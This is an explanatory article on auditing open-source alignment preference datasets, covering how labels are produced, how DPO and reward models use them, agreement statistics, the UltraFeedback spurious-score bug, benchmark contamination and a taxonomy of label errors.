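# Quality Control of Open-Source Alignment Datasets: Reading the Data, Label Errors and the Limits of LLM Raters

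## What an alignment dataset contains and what its labels mean

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on smaller datasets. An alignment dataset is one of these, and it contains prompts, responses, and labels for the quality of the responses. Its most common unit is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones.

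Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert adds that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But no document states the dataset's standard in full. The standard is spread across thousands of separate judgments, so quality control starts with the individual records. On the blog of Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, the research company Goodfire describes a preference dataset as "effectively 'programming' the model" with instructions that nobody can naively inspect or debug.

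### One record, field by field

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the chip company's page for its open preference data, prints a complete record. Shortened, it looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| domain, language | Code; JavaScript |
| context | A user wants a program that scrambles a line of text: reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters within each word, then insert "the first letter of each word" between each pair of letters. The input has at most 20 words. |
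| response1 | A program with all three steps and a check on the 20-word limit, plus a short explanation |
| response2 | A program that reverses words and letters but omits the insertion, plus a long explanation |
| individual_preference | Scores of −1, −3 and −2 from three annotators, each with a written reason |
| overall_preference | −2 |

The context field holds the prompt and, in longer conversations, all the earlier turns. The scores run from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), and the overall preference is the annotators' average, rounded to a whole number.

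The annotators' written rationales let an auditor see the reasons behind a score. Here the annotator who gave −3 wrote that response 1 followed the instruction accurately and thoroughly, while the one who gave −1 wrote only that it came closer to the expected result. Both preferred response 1, but they disagreed on whether it works. Running the programs by hand shows why. For the input "cat", response 1 prints "ttatc" and response 2 prints "tac". If "first letter" means the first letter of the original word, the right output is "tcacc" and both programs fail. If it means the first letter after the reversal, response 1 is correct. NVIDIA's page also gives longer feedback on the same two programs, in which annotators disagreed about the same issue. One marked response 1 down for using the wrong letter, and another judged it fully correct and the prompt ambiguous. A third complained that it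 lacked the word reversal and the 20-word check, though the code contains both. Response 1 is the better of the two on either reading, so the label preferring it is correct.

The record has no field called chosen or rejected. Software derives both from the score. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), response 1 is chosen if the score is negative and response 2 if it is positive. If the score is zero, the code puts response 1 in both fields and sometimes logs a warning. The model learns nothing from a pair of identical responses, but the pair still counts as a row, so auditors should know that it can come from a score of zero.

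### Who or what supplies the label

HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the earliest general-purpose open sets, and people supplied its labels. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the red-teaming task, who tried to provoke bad behaviour, picked the more *harmful* one, so their labels need to be reversed to indicate the better reply. The company largely let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The paper's counts add up to some 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers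 to do much fact-checking, and report that workers often preferred replies with dead web links.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series also uses human annotators, under much tighter rules. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, with at least three rating each response. They scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on five-point scales, for 10,681 prompts with two responses each. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) then added direct comparisons of the same responses, with 7,118 pairs left after filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest release, which has 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering,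 and none of them was allowed to use LLM tools. Code annotators also had to judge whether the program has enough comments and follows an established style, so an auditor who only runs the code is applying a different criterion.

The extra care seems to have helped. NVIDIA's team trained the same 70-billion-parameter model to score responses, separately on HelpSteer2's ten thousand pairs and on the far larger HH-RLHF. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, the HelpSteer2 version reached 88.8% and the HH-RLHF version 73.9%. The labels may not explain the whole gap, since HelpSteer2's responses also came from newer and stronger models.

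*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses an LLM rater, a language model instructed to score or compare responses, instead of human annotators. The dataset has 63,967 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models, for 255,864 responses in all. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses to a prompt together, to keep its scoring consistent, and wrote a rationale for each score. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes GPT-4 can substitute for a fair human annotator.

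Some labels can be assigned without a judge. In mathematics, a program can compare final answers and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert gives another example, a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The developer samples one response with that constraint in the prompt and one without it, then stores both under the full prompt and labels the constrained poem as chosen. A few lines of code can check whether the poem meets the constraint, but not whether it is good.

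Ai2's Dolci data, which the laboratory used for its open model Olmo 3, fits none of these types. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers of the Dolci Think DPO mixture paired two responses to each prompt, labelling the one from Qwen 3 32B chosen and the one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B rejected. The labels are therefore based on which model is stronger. This method takes little effort and is probably right most of the time, but when the small model happens to give the better response, the label is backwards and no rater has checked it. The mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct also includes pairs from an LLM rater, and the developers found that the two kinds of pairs complement each other.

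### From ratings to a single pair

UltraFeedback's ratings are not yet preference pairs. Binarization turns them into pairs, and a small example with invented scores shows how:

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |

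B has the highest mean and becomes the chosen response. One of the other three, at random, becomes the rejected one. A widely used version from the data company Argilla follows this recipe, as Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* documents, and has about 63,600 rows; a later variant keeps all the rejected responses. (UltraFeedback also carries a separate overall score, with a fault that comes up under reading the data by hand.)

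Converting the scores into a preference pair discards the size of the gap between responses. B beats A by a quarter of a point and D by two and a half, yet "B over A" and "B over D" look the same in the finished dataset, and which of them is included is random. Weighting the four scores equally is also a choice, since A would win if only helpfulness and instruction-following counted. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, mainly argues that when the four scores conflict, binarizing them means choosing between values, and the resulting row doesn't record that there was a conflict.

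Ratings can also miss a preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators both rated and compared the same responses, and they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues found pairs derived from ratings "comparatively lackluster" as training data, and suspect that people who rate responses one at a time don't attend to the contrast between them.

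### What training does with a pair

Most methods rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The probability that the chosen response $y_c$ wins against the rejected response $y_r$ is then the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

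Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two points 88%.

A reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs this score. Its training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the dataset, which means adjusting the scores to make the labels as probable as possible. Wrong labels do damage out of proportion to their number because, when the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label produces a larger correction than a correct one, and the correction grows with the model's margin. For example, if the model scores the better response two points higher, a correct label produces a correction of 1 − 0.88, or 0.12, while a flipped label produces one of 0.88, about seven times as large.

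Developers can then use the reward model's scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the ideal assistant for a given reward already contains that reward in its own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

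Here $\pi$ is the assistant's probability of writing $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before the training, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely the assistant stays to the copy. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's score from another's. The difference then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. There are many newer variants, but *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which is one of them, still describes plain DPO as the foundation of the field.

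### Better does not mean right

A chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. Lambert notes that every response to a prompt may be wrong and that a model can still learn from the pair if the label is correct. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged, and no fixed score separates wrong answers from right ones.

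Geng and Lambert (2026, slides in *Research in the Wild*) started with a student model that solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. Finetuning it directly on responses from weak models cut this to 46.4%, while using DPO on pairs of weak responses instead raised it to 81.5%. The differences within the pairs were useful for training even though the responses themselves were poor examples to copy.

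An auditor therefore has to read both responses, because a chosen response that contains a mistake is mislabeled only if the rejected one is better by the dataset's own criterion. Reasonable raters may disagree about which is better without either being wrong. If the criterion is correctness, as in automatically checked mathematics, a wrong chosen response is a label error regardless of the rejected response. Some datasets let annotators decline to choose. The HelpSteer comparisons offer the option "Neither response is valid", and in HelpSteer3-Preference one such vote removes the whole sample. HH-RLHF workers had to continue the conversation with one of the two replies, even if both were bad.

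### How much is public

The HH-RLHF and HelpSteer papers disclose more about their methods than most. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, and that the HelpSteer sets are the largest recent release of human preference data for models. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, he says "very few" rather than none. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta disclosed using over a million comparisons for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 gave one combined figure of 10 million samples for finetuning and preference modelling.

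Little is published about alignment data partly because, as Lambert reports, vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to release it. A small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, and buyers tend to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The annotators' instructions normally stay private too. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. Without the instructions, an outsider can see that a label looks odd but often cannot tell whether it breaks the rule the annotator was following.

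### Measuring agreement

If two raters label the same pairs, the share on which they agree overstates their reliability, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance alone, given how often each rater picks each answer. Say two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and each picks the first response half of the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the raters' picks are split between the two responses. If both raters had picked the first response 90 times out of 100, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of about −0.11.

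Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, which on balanced pairs is a kappa of only 0.26. NVIDIA's figures are much higher, but they use a weighted kappa, which penalises a clash between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw annotations reached 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar annotations for each task, and dropping tasks where even those were more than two points apart, raised the figure to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of samples with an overall preference of zero raised it to 0.878. Filtering out disagreement will raise any measure of agreement, so the last two figures describe the remaining rows and are little evidence of how hard people found the task.

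The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after filtering, but it includes the zeros. Wang and colleagues compare it with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, which they list at 9,125 samples, a count that includes the zeros. The earlier paper reports 0.843 when the zeros are included.

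## Reading the data by hand

An agreement figure can look good even when a few thousand records are plainly wrong. Experienced practitioners therefore read examples before they trust any statistic about a dataset, but many people skip this step. Louis Castricato had built open-source software for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses preference data, when Lambert interviewed him in 2024. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, he recalls hearing from many newcomers who add a dataset to their mixture because it is labeled "safety" and hope that it works, without knowing what it contains.

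A fault that may be obvious to anyone who opens the right record is much harder to find after training. Several times, Castricato removed a random 10% of a preference dataset and trained a model on the rest. Models missing different records behaved differently, but he found the differences very hard to quantify and had almost no way to tell which missing records had caused them.

Reading the data also reveals things that nobody thought to measure. Castricato described going through HH-RLHF with someone from EleutherAI, an open research collective. They found a great deal that would identify a writer as American but nothing that would identify one as South African. The dataset has no column for nationality, so summarizing its columns could not have shown this.

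Practitioners use the term "vibes test" for forming an opinion by reading examples or trying out a model without a fixed metric. The resulting impression is subjective, but a reader can do a good deal to make it more reliable before relying on it.

### A procedure for the first reading

1. Draw 50 to 100 records at random, with a script whose seed others can reuse, and read each one to the end. The first rows of a file are no substitute, because many files keep the records from each source together.
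2. Hide the labels and scores on the first reading and shuffle which response comes first. Write down which response is better by the dataset's own criterion, and how sure you are. Only then look at the label.
3. Sort by every numerical field in turn and read the records at the top and at the bottom.
4. Read a separate sample from each source of prompts.
5. Where the rater left a written reason, read it beside the score.
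6. Log every fault with the record's identifier, its source, the label and a description in plain words.

Hiding the label matters because a reader who knows which response was preferred can nearly always find a reason for the preference. Judging the pairs blind also gives the auditor a first measure of how often they agree with the labels, and a list of disagreements to review.

The log works best in two passes. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on public comparisons of language models. It collected each reviewer's criteria as free text, merged similar ones into a fixed list, and then went through all the examples again using only that list. An auditor needs the second pass because someone who first notices a fault in record 60 was not looking for it in the previous 59.

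The sample from each source matters because sources differ greatly in size. UltraFeedback draws its prompts from six. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a comparison of training methods, gives their sizes, and they translate into a random sample of 100 as follows:

| Source of prompts | Records | Expected in a random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 20,939 | 32.7 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 31.2 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 15.6 |
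| UltraChat | 9,929 | 15.5 |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 3.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 1.3 |

Such a sample could easily miss a fault that occurs only in the smallest source. Reading 30 records from each source solves that, but the results must then be weighted by each source's share of the dataset. Suppose 2 of the 30 FLAN records are wrong and none of the other 150. The raw error rate is 2 in 180, or 1.1%. Since FLAN supplies a third of the dataset, the better estimate is a third of FLAN's 6.7% error rate, or 2.2%.

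### The tens in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback contains the best-known fault that a reader has found in an open preference dataset. The reader found it by sorting the data and then reading the scores alongside the reasons given for them.

GPT-4 judged every UltraFeedback response twice. It rated four aspects of the response, and it separately wrote a critique with advice for improvement and gave an overall score. Hugging Face's H4 team binarized the dataset by the overall score, instead of the mean aspect rating, to build the training pairs for Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still describes and uses pairs made this way, including 61,100 for training.

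In the autumn of 2023, staff at Argilla loaded the data into their annotation software and sorted the records by the score of the chosen response, highest first. Many of the responses at the top were bad. When the staff displayed GPT-4's critique next to each score, they found very negative critiques beside high scores, usually the maximum of 10.

On 27 November, a member of the team, dvsrepo (2023), opened a public bug report titled *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*. dvsrepo had by then gone through a few hundred responses with a score of 10 and, going by the critiques, judged most of them "totally useless". Responses that had earned the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with 10, 8.0 or 7.5. The report gives no cause, but all three values would fit a multiplication by ten (1 becomes 10, 0.8 becomes 8.0, 0.75 becomes 7.5), and dvsrepo proposes dividing by ten to correct them.

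Erroneously high scores do harm out of proportion to their frequency. Zephyr's recipe picks the highest-scoring of four responses, so a useless response with a spurious 10 almost always becomes the chosen one. An erroneously low score would only keep a good response from being chosen.

To estimate the number of affected records, a colleague of dvsrepo ran the critiques through a small model that classifies text as positive or negative, then looked for records with top scores and negative critiques. About 1,800 records had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique, and most of those needed correcting. Records with scores from 8 up to 10 and very negative critiques were mostly acceptable. Reading the critiques again revealed errors, this time in the classifier. One critique stated that the model had not followed the instruction and had provided no output, but the classifier rated it 99%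 positive, perhaps because the critique went on to give polite advice. Argilla later put the number of problematic examples at about 2,000, or 3% of the dataset.

The colleague also posted correlations that show why a summary statistic would have missed the fault. Among the 62,670 records scoring above 5, the correlation between the score and the critique's sentiment was 0.35, roughly what one would expect of a noisy but sound dataset. Among the 9,964 scoring above 9, it was −0.60, meaning that higher scores tended to go with more negative critiques.

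Argilla reported the bug and told the H4 team, which ran an extra experiment to test a different way of building the pairs. While waiting for the original scores to be fixed, Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of the four aspect ratings, as in the worked example in the previous section. This changed the chosen response in about half of the records.

The labels changed in half the dataset, about 32,000 records, but the fault affected only some 2,000, so it can explain at most one changed label in sixteen. In the rest, GPT-4's two rounds of judging favoured different responses. Ties probably account for part of this, since several responses often share a top score. Picking one of the four responses at random would have changed the label three-quarters of the time, and the actual rate of one-half is uncomfortably close to that. Nobody has established which of the two labels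 was right in the remaining 30,000 cases. Argilla checked the new pairs by looking at them, and left open whether the averaged ratings would still do better once someone had repaired the overall scores.

Cui and colleagues had already noticed that the overall score was the weaker signal. They trained two reward models that differed only in which UltraFeedback score they used. On a set of human comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, the model trained on overall scores predicted people's choices 62.0% of the time, and the model trained on aspect ratings did so 65.2% of the time. On three other test sets, the two were within a point of each other. Cui and colleagues suggested that the aspect ratings did better because they are more precise and because scoring four responses side by side keeps the standard constant. Spurious tens would be a third cause if the training scores already contained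 them. A three-point gap on one test out of four gave them little reason to suspect a bug.

### Zephyr and Notus

Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, on the new pairs. It used the same starting model and the same recipe as Zephyr, so the preference data was the only difference. Argilla published these scores:

| Benchmark | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
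| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| ARC | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| HellaSwag | 84.36 | 84.78 |
| MMLU | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Winogrande | 77.74 | 79.40 |
| GSM8K | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| DROP | 9.66 | 8.91 |

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are the two tests of chat quality, and both use GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. The gap of 0.82 points is about seven of its 805 prompts. That is smaller than the uncertainty from chance, which is roughly two points either way on each win rate. On MT-Bench, Zephyr leads by 0.04. Half of the chosen responses were different, but someone who had only these two rows would conclude that the data had hardly changed.

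The other rows are multiple-choice, reading and arithmetic tests. Notus gains about two points on three of them and two and a half on ARC. These gains may reflect a real improvement, but they come from one training run per dataset, and the new pairs differ from the old in far more than the 2,000 faulty records. The comparison therefore can't show how much fixing the fault helped.

Lambert told Castricato a similar story about No Robots, a set of professionally written instructions and answers from Hugging Face. He and his colleagues thought it "obviously our most valuable data", yet adding it to a model "would show up on zero benchmarks". This could reflect a failure of the benchmarks or of their judgment, since their belief that the data was valuable also came from a vibes test. Castricato's experience at Stability AI suggests that the benchmarks were at least partly to blame. Before evaluation,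 the team put a phrase in front of its text describing the model as an AI agent trained by OpenAI, and the scores went up.

### What the same readers missed

The TruthfulQA row in the table is invalid for both models. TruthfulQA is a benchmark that tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, and UltraFeedback contains its questions, so both models had trained on the test. Researchers at Ai2 pointed this out after the release of Notus. Argilla acknowledged that it had not known, and promised to remove the prompts in future. In an Argilla talk, *From GPU-poor to data-rich*, Berenstein (2024) says that Zephyr's developers overlooked the bug, and that Notus's developers fixed it but did not notice the benchmark questions in the data.

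Cui and colleagues disclosed that they included all of TruthfulQA's instructions and ran a contamination check on the finished set of prompts. But Argilla's readers had sorted the data by score, and a TruthfulQA question looks like any other short question. To recognize one, a reader has to know the benchmark by heart or check where the prompt came from.

Reading more records by hand would not necessarily reveal benchmark contamination. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes a set of reward models and their data, reports a search of preference datasets for prompts that share a run of more than seven words with RewardBench. The search found 15,349 such prompts in Preference 700K, a large public dataset. Researchers who inspected contaminated prompts by hand saw no obvious difference from clean ones. Contamination is a relation between two datasets, and a reader sees one record of one dataset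 at a time, so a program should do this check. *SmolTulu* (2024) documents a similar check on the preference data for Ai2's Tülu 3 model, with contamination rates of 0.61% for TruthfulQA, 2.72% for the trivia benchmark PopQA, and zero for several other benchmarks.

It is unclear how much the overlap inflated anyone's score. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a model trained with preference data from the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone scored 55.7 on truthfulness, against 56.6 for the same model without preference training, so training on these prompts alone did not raise the score. The benchmark still can't be used as evidence of a model's truthfulness if the model has trained on it, because nobody can separate what the model learned in general from what it learned about those questions.

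### How many examples are enough

If a share $p$ of the records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one wrong record is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 3% of examples contain an error, which is about the rate of the spurious tens, an afternoon spent reading 50 random examples has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of including at least one.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the error rate when a reader finds no errors. For a clean sample of 100 records, the 95% upper bound is 3%, because an error rate of 3% would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time, and a higher rate even less often. For a clean sample of $n$ records, the bound is close to $3/n$ unless $n$ is small.

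| Records read | Chance of at least one error, if 1% are wrong | If 3% are wrong | If 10% are wrong | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 88% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 99% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 87% | over 99% | over 99% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 0.6% |

Finding no errors in 100 records is weaker evidence than it seems. A dataset the size of UltraFeedback could still contain 1,900 wrong labels. Finding a few errors doesn't establish the rate precisely either. With 3 errors in 100, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, or 400 to 5,400 records in a dataset of that size. Reading by hand can rule out a very high error rate, but telling a 2% rate from a 4% one takes many hundreds of records.

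The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every error. At a 3% error rate, a reader who catches only half of the errors has a 53% chance of noticing at least one in 50 records, rather than 78%. If that reader finds no errors in 100 records, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Errors are especially easy to miss in mathematics and code, because a wrong solution can read as smoothly as a right one.

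A reader can also find an error without understanding it. A random sample of 50 records from UltraFeedback would contain one or two spurious tens, which a reader would probably log as slips by GPT-4, since any large dataset contains a few oddities. Sorting by score put hundreds of these tens on consecutive screens, where the pattern is hard to miss. The 1,800 suspect records make up about 3% of the dataset but at least 18% of the records above the cut-off of 9, and they were the majority of the tens that dvsrepo read.

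The share of bad records at the top of a sorted list cannot be used to estimate the dataset's error rate, because those records are not representative of the rest. Sorting also works only if the reader chooses the right field, and it does not reveal faults that leave every score plausible. An audit needs a random sample to estimate how common errors are, and sorted lists to find errors that share a cause.

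### How far to trust an impression

A score of 10 beside a scathing critique is a clear fault because two fields of the same record contradict each other. Argilla's documentation recommends that people look at their data, and the company makes software for doing so, but this commercial interest doesn't matter when anyone can confirm the fault. Much of what a reader notices is less clear-cut. When a reader reports that the chosen responses "feel preachy" or that the data is "high quality", the sample is usually small, the standard is the reader's own taste, and a confident tone or tidy formatting can sway the verdict.

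Vibes tests remain common. Lambert told Castricato in the Interconnects interview that they were "still a way of life in RLHF", and that less than a year earlier, before MT-Bench, developers could only chat with a model and hope for the best. He saw a problem with automatic scores too, because RLHF is very good at matching a style, and a model that imitates OpenAI's style wins more comparisons on AlpacaEval whether or not it has improved.

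Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 people about this habit. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had met a model that felt markedly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judge an output, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own work. The respondents were volunteers from social media and nearly all technical, so the percentages don't generalise to all users. The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and video reviews. They concluded that people personalise both the prompts they try and the criteria they use to judge the answers.

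They then built an automatic version to see how much each part matters. They wrote four imaginary users, from a beginning student to an advanced developer, and gave each a set of weights for qualities such as clarity and tone. A language model rewrote 100 short Python problems to suit each user. LLM raters compared two models' answers from that user's point of view, in both orders. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won outright, and the weighted qualities decided the rest. This is how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the company's much smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B:

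| Imaginary user | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The column of original prompts matters most to an auditor because all four users got the same problems there and only their criteria differ. The same model loses 97% of the comparisons under one user's criteria and wins 91% under another's. GPT-5.1 tended to answer briefly, which suits a developer's criteria, while the smaller model tended to answer like a tutor, which suits a beginner's. Two people auditing the same preference pairs could disagree just as sharply, so they need to agree on a criterion before they start, and it should be the dataset's own.

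The personalised column shows that the choice of prompts also matters, though the evidence is weaker. Rewriting the prompts changed their length, context and requested style all at once. The effect also varies between models. For a beginner comparing two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, the figure was 54% with either prompt. Six graduate students checked the raters' verdicts on 32 comparisons, which the researchers had filtered for short answers and for agreement between at least two of the raters. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the raters 89% of the time (kappa 0.78), which is high, but the filtering had selected easy cases. Agreement was lower on the personalised prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

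An earlier system starts from the impression itself and asks whether it holds up. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, define a vibe as an axis along which two texts can differ, such as from formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers from models A and B and proposes such axes. Two other language models then score every pair on each axis: 1 if A's answer is higher, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if there is no difference. Each rates the pair twice with the order swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. A useful vibe has to meet three conditions. Different raters must agree on it, and the system discards an axis if Cohen's kappa is below 0.2. It must separate the two models, which the system measures as the average score over all $|D|$ prompts:

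$$\text{separability}(\nu) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \nu(p, o_A, o_B)$$

Here $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the two answers to prompt $p$, and $\nu$ is the score on that axis. If A is friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs and less friendly in 20, the separability is 0.4. Finally, the vibe should help predict which answer people prefer.

The same test works on an alignment dataset if the chosen responses replace model A's and the rejected ones replace model B's. A reader who suspects that the chosen responses are merely friendlier can then have a language model score the whole dataset for friendliness. The simplest suspicion, that longer responses are preferred, can be checked without a language model. The online tool Feedback Forensics computes the average length of preferred and rejected responses, and how often the longer one is preferred.

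An impression can be confirmed and still be unimportant, because many differences that a reader correctly notices have little to do with which answer is better. In real conversations with Llama-3-70b and GPT-4, the vibes that Dunlap and colleagues found predicted which model had written which answer 80% of the time, but predicted the user's preference only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

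Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of an older study, in which 200 people each read 100 to 200 questions with answers from humans and from ChatGPT. VibeCheck found most of what these readers had noticed, including the formal tone, disclaimers and length of ChatGPT's answers. It missed their observation that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues think this is probably because the model that proposes the axes has the same weakness.

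## The kinds of label errors found

After a first reading, the auditor has a log of odd records. Sorting them by cause is useful because an auditor who knows why a record is odd can usually think of a check that will find more of the same kind. Most reported faults in open alignment datasets fall into seven groups.

| Kind of fault | What the auditor sees in the record | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
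| Fault in processing | Two fields that contradict each other, or one value that turns up far too often | Sort and count every field; read scores beside written reasons |
| Label assumed from the model that wrote the response | The same model always wins, and no score or reason explains why | Count wins by model; have a rater compare the responses in shuffled order |
| Inverted preference | The rejected response is plainly better | Blind reading, or a second rater |
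| Both responses fail | Two bad responses, one of them labeled chosen | Blind reading with "both are bad" as an option |
| Fluent but false response rated highly | A confident, tidy answer full of names, figures or sources | Looking up the facts |
| Near-identical prompts with opposite labels | Nothing odd in either record alone | A search for each prompt's closest neighbours, comparing their labels |
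| One label for several criteria that conflict | Each response is better on a different criterion | A separate score for each criterion |

A record can belong to more than one group, and a label in the last group may not be an error at all.

### Labels that no rater chose

Some wrong labels are caused by software bugs. The spurious scores of 10 in UltraFeedback probably arose this way, and they show the typical pattern, in which many records are wrong in the same way. These errors are often the easiest to fix, since one correction to a script can fix them all.

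Other labels come from a rule, as in the part of Dolci where the larger model's response is always the chosen one. Intel's Orca DPO dataset, which has 12,859 pairs, follows a similar rule, and the chosen response is always the one from OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Argilla's tutorial *Clean an existing preference dataset* describes a test of whether those responses are better. Argilla's staff shuffled the two responses in each pair and had GPT-4 Turbo score both and give reasons. The chosen response scored higher in only a little over half of the pairs. The rejected response scored higher in about 2,000 (16%), and about 4,000 (31%) were ties.

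The count of 2,000 may be too low because GPT-4 Turbo may favour the style of the chosen responses, which were written by models from the same family. The count of ties may be too high, because Argilla's code also records a tie when the rater returns no scores. A real tie means that the rater found no difference for a model to learn from, not that the label is inverted.

Argilla then dropped tied pairs, pairs whose better response scored below 8, and pairs whose questions closely matched those in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. That left 5,922 pairs, and Argilla reports that a model trained on them beat the same model trained on the full set. According to a comment in the code, this step filters out unchanged and tied pairs, but the code keeps the unchanged ones. The description also calls the GSM8K questions a test set, but the code loads the training questions. An auditor should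 therefore read the script that built a dataset as well as its description.

### Labels that a rater got wrong

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, present a method for finding suspect labels and print some of the records it found. In one record, from HH-RLHF, the preference is inverted. A user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home and claims to be fine. The dataset marks a reply that suggests trying to drive as a test before leaving as better than one that advises against driving if the user feels drunk and offers to call an Uber.

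A reader who judged the replies before seeing the label would catch this inversion at once, but couldn't tell the cause from one record. The crowdworker may have misread the replies or clicked the wrong button. Or the label may come from the red-teaming task, where workers picked the more harmful reply, and nobody reversed it. Many such inversions from one source would suggest a processing error.

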